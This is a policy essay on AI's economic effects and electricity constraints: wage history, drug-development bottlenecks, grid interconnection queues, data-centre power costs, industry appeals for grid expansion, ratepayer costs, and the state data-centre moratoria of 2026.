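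The two historians also disagree about who received the gains. Allen estimates that labour's share of national income fell from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 44.4 per cent in 1860, while Crafts estimates that it rose to 60.2 per cent. Both start with the same wages but divide them by different prices. Workers spent their wages on food and rent, while Britain produced a great deal of cotton cloth, which was rapidly becoming cheaper. Wages lagged behind output when adjusted for the prices of what workers bought, but kept up when adjusted for the prices of what they made. Crafts argues that the second measure is the right one for calculating shares. Profits still grew in his figures, but mostly at the expense of landowners.

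Crafts finds it striking that in the fifty years to 1820, output per worker rose by only 15.9 per cent and workers' purchasing power by only 11.6 per cent. The population was growing so fast that in earlier times real wages would have fallen by about a quarter. On this reading, British workers suffered from too little technological progress.

In both accounts, workers' living standards rose very little for at least a generation during one of the most valuable technological changes in history. A large final benefit therefore does not guarantee that the people who live through a change will share in it. The episode is much weaker evidence that a slower Industrial Revolution would have treated workers better, because there was no slower one to compare it with, and machinery was already spreading slowly compared with the pace people now expect of AI.

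### From code to wages

Large gains at one stage of production often shrink before they reach the public. In software, AI now writes much of the code, but someone still has to decide what a program should do, test it, make it secure and persuade people to use it. If writing code is a third of the work of releasing a program, and AI makes that third five times as fast, a team can release only about 36 per cent more programs, and some of those will have no users.

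Profits are an unreliable measure of how much the public benefits. In the invented example of the 100,000 workers, companies saved most when the economy gained least. But if rival companies all use AI to cut costs and then compete on price, customers get the savings and profits hardly move. Nordhaus's figure for how little of a technology's value its creators capture is another reason not to treat flat profits as proof that a technology is useless.

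Employment figures are also easy to misread. A company that needs fewer people can stop hiring before it dismisses anyone, so any effect of AI would probably appear first among young people looking for their first job. Researchers can compare young people in occupations that AI can do with those in occupations it can't. But the employment gap between the two groups can widen while total employment stays the same, and it can widen for reasons other than AI, such as a fall in demand for software after a boom.

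### What AI would not shorten in medicine

Much of the case against delay, including the count of deaths delay would cause, depends on medicine. AI affects some stages of drug development more than others. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it takes three years to find a promising molecule, seven to test it on patients, and two to get approval and build up production. If AI cuts the first stage to three months, the drug arrives after a little over nine years instead of twelve. Even if AI cut that stage to nothing, it would save only three more months unless it also shortened the others.

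Human trials are the hardest stage to speed up. A trial that measures whether patients survive for five years takes five years, unless researchers find an early sign, such as a change in the blood, that reliably predicts survival. AI may help find such signs, and may one day simulate the body well enough to replace some trials. But regulators would want those predictions confirmed in real patients first, which also takes years.

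AI could do more by choosing better drugs to test than by proposing more of them. If hospitals can run trials for 50 drugs a year and one in ten succeeds, patients get five new treatments a year. Raising the success rate to one in five would double that number without shortening any trial. Proposing ten times as many molecules of the same quality would mostly lengthen the queue for trials.

Delaying AI would do little harm if the drugs it helped discover would otherwise have waited in a queue for trials. But without a queue, a drug that researchers discover a year later reaches patients a year later, however long the trials take. Slow trials do limit how much even faster AI can add, and they mean that many people who are ill today will die before AI-designed drugs reach them, whether or not AI is delayed.

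Manufacturing and regulation also take time. Better software speeds up only part of the work of building a factory, equipping it and training its staff. A government can approve drugs faster by hiring more reviewers or accepting different evidence, neither of which requires better AI. Someone who wants cures sooner might therefore do better to fund trials and factories than a larger AI model.

Better AI can bring benefits almost at once in some sciences, because their results don't need the clinical testing that most medical advances do. A computer can check a mathematical proof in minutes if it is written in a suitable formal language, and a faster algorithm is useful as soon as someone installs it.

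### Whether slow adoption is protection enough

Many opponents of a slowdown argue that slow adoption already provides one. If AI spreads as slowly as *AI as Normal Technology* forecasts, workers will have years to adjust, and a six-month halt in AI training would make few jobs safer.

This is a good argument against slowing frontier training to protect jobs. A tax on automation or better unemployment insurance acts where the harm occurs. But even slow adoption does damage if it outpaces the movement of workers, and if Lehr and Restrepo are right, very few workers move each year. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, adoption takes 16 years to get halfway without intervention, which is still six years too fast.

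The delay could also shrink. Companies took a long time to adopt electric motors because they had to redesign their factories. They would have to change much less to adopt an AI agent that can use the same software and read the same e-mails as an employee. If models keep improving while companies hesitate, there will be more jobs that AI could do but doesn't yet do. A recession, or one successful competitor, might then push a whole industry to automate in a few years, as in the fast version of the worked example. Slower development would leave fewer jobs exposed to such a rush.

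Slow adoption protects least against dangers that don't depend on customers adopting AI. A company that has never used AI can still have its data stolen by someone else's AI agents.

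## How electricity limits AI, and what faster grids would change

Plans to speed up AI often begin with electricity because governments can do little about algorithms but write many of the rules for power plants and power lines. The effect of building grids faster depends on which part of the electricity supply is short. A new data centre may wait five years for a connection even in a region that generates plenty of electricity over a year.

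### How a large data centre gets its power

Engineers measure a data centre by the power it draws. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Stargate, the campus OpenAI and its partners are building in Abilene, Texas, should draw 1.2 GW at its peak, as much as 313,000 American homes, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*.

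The developer of such a site starts by asking the local utility for a connection. Engineers at the utility or the regional grid operator then simulate the network at its busiest, with the data centre drawing full power, and look for lines and transformers that would overload. They work out which upgrades the network needs and estimate the cost. If the developer accepts, it signs an agreement and the utility starts building the upgrades. New power plants go through a similar process in a separate queue. The median plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023.

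Engineers often have to redo studies because a project has dropped out of the queue. They had studied the projects behind it on the assumption that it would go forward with its upgrades. Many grid operators now study projects in groups, so that a single withdrawal changes less.

Equipment shortages add further delay. *Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), cites waits of two to five years in mid-2024 for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, compared with less than a year in 2020. Some utilities reported total waits of seven to ten years for large new customers. Gas turbine makers had sold their output more than six years ahead, according to *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (Lovins, 2025). *Build AI in America* (Anthropic, 2025) estimates that a new transmission line takes more than ten years on average, while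 a gigawatt data centre takes up to two years to build, so a data centre can be finished and full of chips before the line it needs is ready.

The rules are also unfinished. PJM runs the largest American grid, which stretches from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission, found that PJM's rules appeared unjust, partly because they lacked clear procedures for serving very large users. FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) gave PJM 60 days to defend the rules or propose changes. The law firm Willkie explained in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026) that FERC dealt with each operator separately instead of imposing a single national tariff. Another firm, Holland & Knight (2026), noted that none of the new services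 PJM was designing for data centres beside power plants was fully settled.

### Energy, peak capacity and connections

People who say that AI is short of power may mean any of three things. One is a shortage of energy, which means that power plants cannot generate enough electricity over a whole year. The United States does not have this shortage. In the 22 large grid areas that Norris and his colleagues studied, average demand was about 53 per cent of peak demand, so much of the equipment stands idle most of the time.

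A shortage of capacity means there are too few power plants for the few hours when demand peaks, such as a very hot afternoon. Some places have this shortage. In 2025 PJM could not buy as much future generating capacity as it expected to need, and the cost of its capacity auction rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in a year. A shortage of connections means the electricity exists but cannot reach the site because a study, line or substation is unfinished. Works in Progress describes this as the main obstacle.

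The right remedy depends on which of these is missing. A new nuclear plant generates a great deal of energy but doesn't help a data centre behind an overloaded substation. A battery can relieve a peak by storing electricity at night and releasing it in the afternoon, although it generates none itself.

### How much power AI needs

AI data centres worldwide could draw about 30 GW at the end of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Lovins wrote in May 2025 that data centres of all kinds, most of them not doing AI work, used 4 to 5 per cent of American electricity and about 1.5 per cent of the world's.

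Forecasts of electricity demand from AI and data centres vary widely. Anthropic expected the American AI industry to need at least 50 GW by 2028. Epoch AI thought that, if growth continued, AI could plausibly need more than 50 GW in the United States and more than 100 GW worldwide by 2030. PJM expected its peak demand to rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for 30 GW. In January 2026 it lowered its forecast for 2030 by less than 1 GW.

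Requests for grid connections far exceed all these figures. In October 2025, developers were asking to connect 143.5 GW of data centres to the main Texas grid, whose highest demand ever was 85.9 GW. Many requests are duplicates. A developer that needs one site may apply in five places to see which utility answers first, so 1 GW of real demand appears as 5 GW in the queues. Other requests come from speculators who have no customer yet. Developers lose little by making a request compared with losing a place in the queue, and longer queues give everyone more reason to apply early.

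Since 2000, applicants have withdrawn 72 per cent of requests to connect to the grid. Most of those requests were for power plants, but if Texan data centres withdrew at the same rate, about 40 GW would still go ahead, equal to nearly half the state's record demand.

Utilities partly rely on such requests when they forecast. Between 2022 and 2025, their combined forecast of five-year growth in peak demand rose from 24 to 166 GW. The consultancy Grid Strategies, in *Hard numbers and projections of data center impacts on power loads*, judged the data-centre part of the later figure about 25 GW too high. Lovins, a long-standing advocate of energy efficiency, fears that companies will overbuild again. In 1999 the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020, and companies built hundreds of power plants that nobody needed.

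But some forecasts have also been too low. Anthropic cites a 2023 forecast that AI would need 14 to 19 GW worldwide by 2028. By Epoch's count, the industry was already well past that level at the end of 2025.

### What a year of waiting costs

Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI data centre, as a rough calculation for a one-gigawatt site shows. The 1.2 GW Abilene campus should cost well over $40 billion, or at least $33 billion per gigawatt. About $10 billion of that would pay for the building and its power and cooling systems, using the figure in Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* The remaining $23 billion would buy chips and other computing equipment. The table assumes that the site draws full power all year, buys electricity at $70 per megawatt-hour, and replaces its chips after five years and its building after twenty.

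| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 8.76 million megawatt-hours × $70 | $0.6 billion |
| Chips and other equipment | $23 billion ÷ 5 | $4.6 billion |
| Building | $10 billion ÷ 20 | $0.5 billion |
| Total | | $5.7 billion |

Electricity makes up about 11 per cent of the yearly cost, and less once the developer pays interest on $33 billion. Even if equipment were half the price, the share would be under a fifth. Doubling the price of electricity would therefore raise the yearly cost by about a tenth, while a year without power would waste $5.1 billion of chips and buildings. Spread over five years of electricity, that loss equals $116 per megawatt-hour. A developer with its chips already in place could therefore pay about $186 per megawatt-hour instead of $70 and do no worse than if it started a year late at the lower price.

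That is why xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not wait for the grid in Memphis. Its data centre reportedly opened in 2024 with only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. If power from on-site turbines costs $110 per megawatt-hour, a one-gigawatt site would pay an extra $350 million a year, which is what it would lose by standing idle for 25 days.

Developers want what the newsletter Hyperdimensional calls "time to power", and cheaper electricity is worth little to them by comparison. The calculation overstates the loss for a company that can order its chips to arrive with the power, since no chips would sit idle and the company might get better ones by waiting. But it would still lose a year of revenue, and perhaps its place among the leading developers.

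### What could bring power sooner

Quicker permits help only sites where construction has not started. Anthropic, which would benefit from faster construction, wants the government to offer federal land, where developers can avoid local zoning, and to review the environmental effects of many data centres together. These changes could save a project years of preparation, but they would not increase the supply of transformers. Construction also takes up to two years, so a site that gets its permit at the end of 2026 would start operating around the end of 2028.

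Transmission lines take even longer to build. A long line usually needs approval from every state it crosses, and landowners and officials in states that gain little from it have good reason to object. Utilities can sometimes get more out of an existing route by installing better wires, which avoids most of those objections. Anthropic proposes that the Department of Energy partner in new lines so that they can skip some state reviews. Even then, most lines proposed today would be finished too late for the models of 2028.

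Reforming the interconnection process can bring quicker gains, because some of the delay is only paperwork and queueing. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in a fast lane, so that developers who are confident of building would outbid speculators. In early 2026 the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs a grid in the central United States, won approval for a separate, faster process for power plants that serve a large user no more than two substations away. Such reforms can take effect within a year or two, but they cannot help where the grid has no spare capacity.

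On-site gas has been the fastest source of large amounts of power for companies that already had turbines or could rent them. With a backlog as long as Lovins describes, a developer ordering a new turbine would wait until the 2030s. Smaller engines, fuel cells and batteries supply some of the missing power at a higher price. Grid power is also more reliable, since a site with its own plant needs spare machines in case one breaks down.

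Solar panels and batteries take less time to build than gas or nuclear plants. Battery capacity on the Texas grid grew from almost nothing in 2020 to 8.6 GW in October 2025, and Lovins expected solar, wind and storage to make up 93 per cent of new American capacity that year. He proposes building them, together with data centres, beside gas plants that seldom run. Each site would already have a grid connection, and the gas plant could cover long dark or windless spells.

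Nuclear power suits a data centre's steady demand but takes the longest to add. Owners can restart a recently closed reactor within a few years, but few such reactors exist. A new reactor ordered today would probably not run until well into the 2030s. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy before then has little reason to count on nuclear power, whatever its merits for the wider grid.

### The Duke study of flexible data centres

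A data centre could also connect before the upgrades are ready if it agrees to use less power when the grid is under strain. Norris and his colleagues asked how much new demand American grids could take on that condition. They collected hourly demand from 2016 to 2024 for 22 grid areas, which together serve 95 per cent of the country's peak demand. For each area they took the highest demand recorded in summer and in winter as the limit the grid can serve. Then they added a constant new load to every hour and measured how often the total went over the limit:

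share of new load cut = Σ max(0, D + L − P) ÷ (L × 8,760)

Here D is the existing demand in each hour, L is the new load, P is the limit for the season, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. If a grid with a limit of 100 GW gains 10 GW of data centres, they run normally when existing demand is 90 GW or less. At 94 GW they must cut their use by 4 GW, and at 100 GW they must stop drawing power. The researchers raised L until the average share of the new load that was cut reached a chosen level.

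| Share of new load cut | New load the grids could take | Hours a year with any cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

In 88 per cent of the hours with a cut, the data centres could keep at least half their power. Hyperdimensional describes the first row as about 22 hours a year, the total if every cut were a complete shutdown. At the one-gigawatt site, losing 0.25 per cent of a year's use would waste about $13 million of chip and building time, compared with $5.1 billion lost to a year's wait. Operators could avoid the $13 million loss by running batteries, moving work to another region or slowing the chips. Google has already reduced non-urgent computing at some data centres when local grids were short of power.

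The study's weakest point, which the researchers acknowledge, is that it leaves out the transmission network. It treats each grid area as a single pool, so a data centre might stay within the area's total and still overload the only line into its county. The researchers call the result a first estimate and warn against reading it as the amount that could really connect. The study also assumes that plants which met a summer peak are available in April and October, when owners often shut them for maintenance. Any spare capacity that electric cars or factories use is also unavailable to data centres. However, the study ignores the reserve plants that grids keep beyond their expected peak, and counting them would raise the estimate.

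The national total also doesn't show whether there is room where developers want to build. In PJM's area the study found room for about 18 GW at a cut of 0.5 per cent and 24 GW at 1 per cent. PJM expects 30 GW of growth from data centres by 2030, so it would need new plants even if every data centre were flexible.

A reader of Hyperdimensional doubted that OpenAI would ever interrupt an important training run for two days. Cuts of about two hours are much easier to manage, because developers regularly save a model's progress during training and can resume from there. Interrupting service to customers is harder, because they expect answers even on a hot afternoon. Latitude Media's *The long term grid impacts of data center flexibility* lists strict contracts with cloud customers and the question of who would enforce a cut among the obstacles. It also reports that Norris has since taken an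 energy policy job at Google, a company that would gain from faster grid connections.

Grid operators have begun to try the idea. In June 2026 FERC approved an SPP service that supplies large users whenever there is power to spare, for up to seven years, while they arrange permanent supply. PJM's board has approved a framework that lets data centres connect faster if they bring their own generation or accept early power cuts. This remedy could release tens of gigawatts sooner than any other, because most of the equipment already exists.

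### From gigawatts to better models

More power makes AI more capable only if developers can turn it into training compute. A watt is one joule of energy per second, so

training compute = power used for training × operations per joule × fraction of peak speed achieved × seconds of training

Epoch AI lists a planned 5 GW campus in the United Arab Emirates with an estimated peak of 2 × 10²² operations a second, which works out to 4 × 10¹² operations per joule. At that efficiency, a 1 GW campus running for 100 days at 40 per cent of peak speed would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ operations.

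One such run would use little of a country's new power. Epoch estimates that developers split their power about equally between training, experiments and inference. Inference can run in many medium-sized data centres near customers, but a large training run works best in one place. Anthropic expected to need single sites of 2 GW in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028. Ten 100 MW connections are therefore much less useful for frontier training than one 1 GW connection, though researchers are working on ways to train across distant sites.

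The last step, from compute to capability, can be measured in time. Take the earlier estimate that effective compute, which combines training compute with better algorithms, grows 15- to 30-fold a year. Suppose faster grids add 5 GW to an American AI industry of 50 GW, and every use of power grows by the same 10 per cent. Developers would then reach each level of capability earlier by

ln 1.1 ÷ ln 15 = 0.035 years, or about 13 days

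At 30-fold growth, the gain would be about 10 days. Doubling the power would bring models forward by two and a half to three months. These figures don't include the effect of extra experiments, which might improve algorithms faster. They also depend on developers being able to fill the new sites, and 5 GW would cost them more than $160 billion at Abilene's prices.

Power has a much larger effect if a shortage slows growth year after year. Suppose training compute would grow fivefold a year with enough power but only two and a half times without it, while algorithms become three times as efficient each year either way. Effective compute would then grow 7.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold, and a year's progress would take 16 months. Better grids could therefore bring AI progress forward by days or by years, depending mainly on whether electricity is the input holding developers back.

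### Whether power is the tightest limit

A data centre needs both power and chips, and whichever runs out first limits its output. If a company has chips that draw 20 GW and grid connections for 22 GW, another 5 GW of connections doesn't increase its output. If it has connections for only 15 GW, another 5 GW lets it switch on the remaining quarter of its chips.

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that electricity limits American computing more than any other input. The heads of Nvidia, Meta and OpenAI have all described power as a limit on what they can build. They would gain from public help with it, but their companies' spending supports what they say, since a company would hardly run a data centre on its own turbines for months if the grid could supply it. In April 2025 Epoch projected that the leading AI supercomputer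 of 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 GW of power. It expected companies to find the chips and the money more easily than the power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*.

By December 2025, four people at Epoch were arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. The growth to 30 GW supports their view, because it happened despite the queues. The price calculation supports it too, because a buyer who can pay two and a half times the usual price can get electricity in many ways, including turbines, batteries, flexible contracts and sites in other countries.

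Advanced chips have fewer substitutes. An AI processor cannot work without stacks of very fast memory, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. A new memory factory takes years to build and equip, and a developer short of memory can't rent a temporary supply, as it might rent a turbine when short of power. China shows that abundant power is not enough to lead in AI. It added more than 400 GW to its grid in 2024, while the United States added several dozen, yet Anthropic wrote the following summer that the most capable models came mainly from American companies. American export controls restrict the chips that Chinese developers can buy.

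Other obstacles can be mistaken for a shortage of power. Electricians are scarce in some areas, and local opposition has delayed or blocked many projects, as Korolov (2026) reported in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting*. Faster grid studies would not help projects that local opposition has blocked.

Power was clearly the tightest limit for some sites in 2026, especially very large ones in crowded parts of the grid, but the evidence that it was the tightest for the whole industry is much weaker. If power is the limit, unused chips should pile up in warehouses, whereas a shortage of memory or processors should leave data centers that already have power partly empty. Companies seldom publish figures on either. Power is more likely to be the tightest limit around 2028, when developers want single sites of 5 GW, because a site that large cannot be supplied by adding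 small amounts of spare capacity over time.

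## Whether power grids should be rebuilt to speed AI

Since early 2025, technology executives and American officials have asked for an exceptional national effort to supply AI with electricity. In November 2026, voters in several states elected governors who had promised to halt new data centres until stricter rules were in place. A country can also let developers find and pay for their own power, without a national programme or a halt to new data centres.

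### What the industry and the White House asked for

Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made the best-known appeal for a larger grid when he testified to a committee of Congress on 9 April 2025. In his *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt* (2025), he wrote that the prosperity expected from AI would "depend entirely on a modern, resilient, and vastly expanded energy infrastructure". He called for a massive expansion of the grid and for the United States to make fusion power a national priority.

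The 99 percent figure that spread from the hearing is almost certainly wrong. According to the official U.S. House of Representatives transcript, Schmidt said many people expect the industry's share of electricity generation to go "from 3 percent to 99 percent". Iyer's *Transcript* (2025), published by Tech Policy Press, has the same words but includes a note to check quotations against the audio. The figure also appeared in the headline of an article by Joe Wilkins on the technology news site Futurism.

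Schmidt probably said 9 per cent. In his next sentence he said data centres would most likely need an extra 29 GW by 2027 and another 67 GW by 2030. The total, 96 GW, is about 8 per cent of the 1,251 GW of American generating capacity that OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) reports. Because data centres run day and night and many power plants don't, the centres would use a larger share of the electricity generated, but still far less than 99 per cent.

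Schmidt's written testimony contains another doubtful number, that future computing may need "100x more energy". David Turk, a former deputy energy secretary, told the same hearing that data centres used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023. A hundred times that would be more than four times all the electricity the country generated. Schmidt gave no date, so nobody can disprove the figure or use it to plan a grid.

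In July 2025, Anthropic's *Build AI in America* called the project "a national security and economic imperative" and argued that the president could do what was needed without new powers from Congress. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published the same month, stated that AI challenges the country to build "vastly greater energy generation than we have today". Its grid recommendations begin more modestly, with protecting the existing power supply, according to a summary by the American Public Power Association.

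The largest request came from OpenAI, whose head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), wrote to the White House science office on 27 October to propose a national target of 100 GW of new capacity a year. The United States had added 51 GW in 2024 and China 429 GW, a difference he called the "electron gap". OpenAI's *Seizing the AI opportunity* called electrons "the new oil". Three weeks later Andreessen's firm, a16z, published its own agenda, *Speed-to-Power* (Perault, 2025). Perault also wanted faster permits, but he worried most that the largest technology companies would buy up the available power before start-ups could.

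### The argument, premise by premise

These appeals differ in detail but rest on roughly the same argument:

1. AI will bring large benefits, and people lose a good deal if it arrives later.
2. A shortage of electricity is holding AI back.
3. Governments can relieve the shortage soon enough to matter.
4. The public would gain more from this than it would pay.

Showing that delay is harmful requires an estimate of what people would gain from having AI a year sooner, which is much less certain than AI's total value. The appeals mostly omit this estimate. Lehane cites an internal OpenAI analysis in which the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure adds more than 5 per cent to economic output over three years. But output includes spending on construction and equipment, so it would rise even if the finished data centres stood empty, just as it would if the trillion dollars were spent on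 hospitals.

Schmidt, Lehane and the White House also argue that America must reach advanced AI before China does. If so, a few months might matter a great deal. But they would need to show that electricity would decide the race. So far it hasn't, since American companies have kept their lead in models while China has built far more power plants.

The evidence that electricity is holding AI back is good for very large single sites but thin for the industry as a whole. *Eric Schmidt: big tech should power its own AI ambitions* (2026) cites an analysis of nearly 800 large projects, which found that up to half the capacity due in 2026 was unlikely to arrive on schedule. This confirms that projects are late, but Schmidt writes that the reasons vary.

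Public action on power grids is slow to produce results. A large data centre takes up to two years to build, so new permit rules would now mostly help the models of 2029 and later. Transmission lines take longer still, and Lehane cites the Cardinal-Hickory Creek line in the Midwest, which took 13 years. New long-distance lines would therefore be little help if AI transforms the economy by 2030, and there is less reason to treat grid construction as an emergency if the change takes decades. The appeals for rebuilding are most persuasive to people in between, who think AI will continue to need much more power well into the 2030s.

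Whether public help is worth its cost depends partly on whether developers would have solved the problem without it. A finished one-gigawatt site without power wastes about $5 billion a year, so its owner already has a strong reason to pay for electricity. If the government buys what the developer would have bought anyway, taxpayers lose money and AI arrives no sooner. Public action matters most where money alone can't solve the problem, such as when a project needs a permit that only a government can issue.

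### Checking claims from people who stand to gain

Everyone who made these appeals would benefit if Congress or the White House agreed. Wilkins accuses Schmidt of trying to frighten lawmakers into giving the industry what it wants, and notes that Schmidt invested in AI start-ups while he chaired a national commission on AI. Readers therefore have reason to check Schmidt's claims, but the accusation doesn't show that any of them are false. Companies waiting for grid connections know better than most outsiders how long the wait is. Critics' claims need checking too, and Wilkins repeated the 99 per cent figure without questioning it.

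Schmidt told Congress that he invests in fusion but that it would not arrive soon enough to meet the need. His statement about the timing is more convincing than his request to make fusion a national priority, because it goes against his interest as an investor.

Perault writes that the Department of Energy expects data centres to use 12 per cent of American electricity by 2028. Turk described the forecast, which came from one of the department's laboratories, as a range from 6.7 to 12 per cent. Demand grows quickly either way, but a utility that builds for the top of the range could spend a great deal on equipment that nobody uses.

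Commercial interests also affect which remedy people prefer. OpenAI builds data centres and asks for tax credits for them. Perault's firm invests in start-ups, and he wants the biggest companies to pay for their own grid upgrades. He may be right, even though that policy suits his firm.

### Permits, priority and public money

Requests for "more power for AI" combine three kinds of help, each with different losers.

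| Kind of help | Examples from the appeals | Who may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Removing obstacles | Shorter environmental reviews, sites on federal land without local zoning | Neighbours, if a review would have found a real problem |
| Granting priority | A fast track on which simple AI projects "skip the line", compulsory connections for national security | Whoever was waiting in the same queue |
| Shifting costs | Tax credits for AI data centres, public loans and grants for power lines | Taxpayers and other electricity customers |

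Removing an obstacle that only causes delay can leave the public no worse off. Lehane wants automatic penalties when grid studies are late, which would help a wind farm or a factory as much as a data centre. But some obstacles are rules that are useful to people outside the industry. Perault urges caution about making data centres report their electricity and water use, because small companies would struggle with the paperwork. But without those reports, the public can't check whether a shortage is real or who is causing it.

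Giving AI data centres priority in the queue is harder to defend, because it pushes other projects back. Manish Bhatia of Micron told the hearing that each of the company's full-size American memory factories would need about 400 megawatts. AI chips don't work without memory, so a data centre that took a factory's place in the queue could slow AI. Auctioning early places avoids some of this risk because the factory could bid too, whereas an official who ranks AI first would have to know which project matters more to AI.

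Lehane wants Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. If a credit at a hypothetical rate of 25 per cent applied to the full cost of a $33 billion site, taxpayers would give up $8.25 billion, enough to pay the site's electricity bill for more than 13 years.

### How grid costs reach a household bill

Electricity customers can end up subsidising a data centre without any vote in Congress. A utility that builds a power line normally recovers the cost from its customers over several decades, plus a return for its investors, and state regulators decide how to divide the charge. Perault describes how regulators eager to attract a large data centre can let the utility spread the cost of its upgrades over all customers, so that households and small businesses pay for equipment they did not need.

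An example with invented figures shows the amounts. A utility serves a million households, which each use 10 megawatt-hours a year, and businesses that use the same amount in total. A developer plans a data centre that would use as much as all the households together, which means drawing about 1.1 GW day and night. The utility spends $1 billion on lines and substations for it and recovers the money in equal yearly payments over 30 years, with a 7 per cent return:

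yearly charge = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) = $1 billion × 0.07 ÷ (1 − 1.07⁻³⁰) ≈ $81 million

| What happens | Change in each household's yearly bill |
|---|---|
| The data centre pays the whole charge | None |
| All customers share the charge according to use | +$27 |
| The data centre never opens and nobody guaranteed the cost | +$40 |
| The data centre pays the charge but pushes up the price of power by $3 per megawatt-hour | +$30 |
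| The data centre pays the charge and another $100 million a year towards the existing grid | −$50 |

Households pay most when the data centre never opens, because fewer customers share the charge. Developers abandon many projects, but usually before the utility has spent much. A utility can protect its customers by requiring a deposit or a contract under which the developer pays whether or not it uses the line.

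The contract has to last long enough to protect other customers. Early payments go mostly towards investors' returns, as early mortgage payments go mostly towards interest, so after 15 years the utility would still have about $734 million of the original $1 billion to recover. If the developer left then, other customers would pay $40 a year per household for another 15 years. The company that signs the contract also has to be able to pay. If that company is a small subsidiary the developer set up to run the site, it may not have enough money to cover what it owes.

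None of this has to deter a serious developer, because the whole charge of $81 million is about 1.4 per cent of the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt AI site. A company that refuses to pay it is probably unsure whether it will build, and the regulator needs to know that.

The last row of the table is the industry's best reply to people worried about their electricity bills. Much of the grid's capacity is unused outside peak hours. A large customer that helps pay for existing equipment reduces what everyone else has to pay, as long as it doesn't force the utility to build for a higher peak.

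### Promises that developers will pay

By early 2026 the industry had largely accepted that it should cover the energy costs it creates. In March, Trump gathered technology executives at the White House to sign a pledge not to raise consumers' energy prices. Microsoft had already committed to paying rates that cover the full cost of its data centres' energy, and OpenAI had committed to keeping its operations from raising electricity prices. Anthropic had promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its facilities require.

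A promise to pay for upgrades protects households from the charge for new lines but not from a higher price for power, which adds $30 to the bill in the example. That effect can be large. The cost of PJM's capacity auction rose by $12.5 billion in a year, and ordinary customers paid much of the increase, whoever had caused it. A promise not to raise prices covers both effects but is hard to check, because fuel costs and repairs also raise bills and nobody can observe what prices would have been without the data centre. Regulators can make a promise more reliable by writing it into the utility's rates, so that a company can't drop it when money is short.

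Schmidt argued in March that temporarily covering costs is different from eliminating them. He wants data centres built beside their own power plants, with the grid as a backup. His emphasis has changed since his appeal to Congress a year earlier, and the plan suits his business, since he co-founded and chairs Bolt, a data-centre and energy company. It would spare households some of the cost, but a backup connection still needs lines that can carry the site's full demand when its own plant fails. Households avoid that expense only if the data centre pays for the connection even in years when it hardly uses it.

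### A grid worth building anyway

The United States has good reasons to build more grid even if AI disappoints. Bhatia cited an estimate that American demand could rise by 128 GW in five years, partly to supply new factories. Schmidt testified that much of the network is old and vulnerable to extreme weather and cyberattacks. According to Perault, 2,600 GW of energy projects were waiting to connect to the grid in late 2023, more than twice the capacity of all existing American power plants, and over 95 per cent of it was zero-carbon. Households would benefit if the cheaper plants in that queue could start sooner.

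Most of OpenAI's target of 100 GW a year is for the rest of the economy. Schmidt's estimate for data centres comes to about 19 GW a year up to 2030, less than a fifth of the target. Data centres' share would be higher if solar farms supplied them, because a gigawatt of panels produces far less electricity over a year than a one-gigawatt data centre uses. Lehane says openly that the target also covers ordinary demand and replacements for old plants. Those are reasonable grounds for building, but they apply whether or not AI arrives sooner.

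A government can allow for this when it decides what to pay for. Suppose a $3 billion power line would save existing customers $200 million a year by bringing in cheaper electricity, but would cost about $242 million a year on the same terms as before. Without AI, it would not quite be worth building. If a data centre would also use the line, the developer could guarantee the missing $42 million a year, and the public would lose nothing if the data centre never opened. A substation that serves only one campus has no such public value, so the developer should guarantee its full cost.

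People who want AI to slow down may still be uneasy about expanding the grid for general use, since that will help AI too. Data-centre developers can outbid almost everyone for electricity, so they may take much of any new supply. But refusing useful power lines because AI companies might use them would also deprive factories and households of cheaper electricity.

### The moratoria of 2026

By March 2026 at least six states were considering pauses on data-centre construction, as Schmidt noted with alarm. New York issued an order restricting new data centres in July. In August Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, paused new grid approvals and state permits for data centres, and he expanded the pause in September, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*.

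Abbott's opponent, Gina Hinojosa, promised to go further than he had, and she beat him in November. Bickerton (2026) reports in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* that she wants an immediate moratorium until the legislature passes protections for Texans. Her conditions include skilled union labour and an end to secrecy agreements. Republicans still control the state Senate, so she will need their agreement to pass the laws that would end the moratorium. Without it, the moratorium could easily last longer than its supporters intend.

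Governors-elect in other states have similar plans. In Ohio, Amy Acton favours a moratorium until data centres meet conditions such as paying all their utility costs and supplying their own energy. Keisha Lance Bottoms wants to pause all new data-centre construction in Georgia. By Cleanview's count, nine states have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause, and those states have 158.6 GW of planned data centres, or 41 per cent of the national total.

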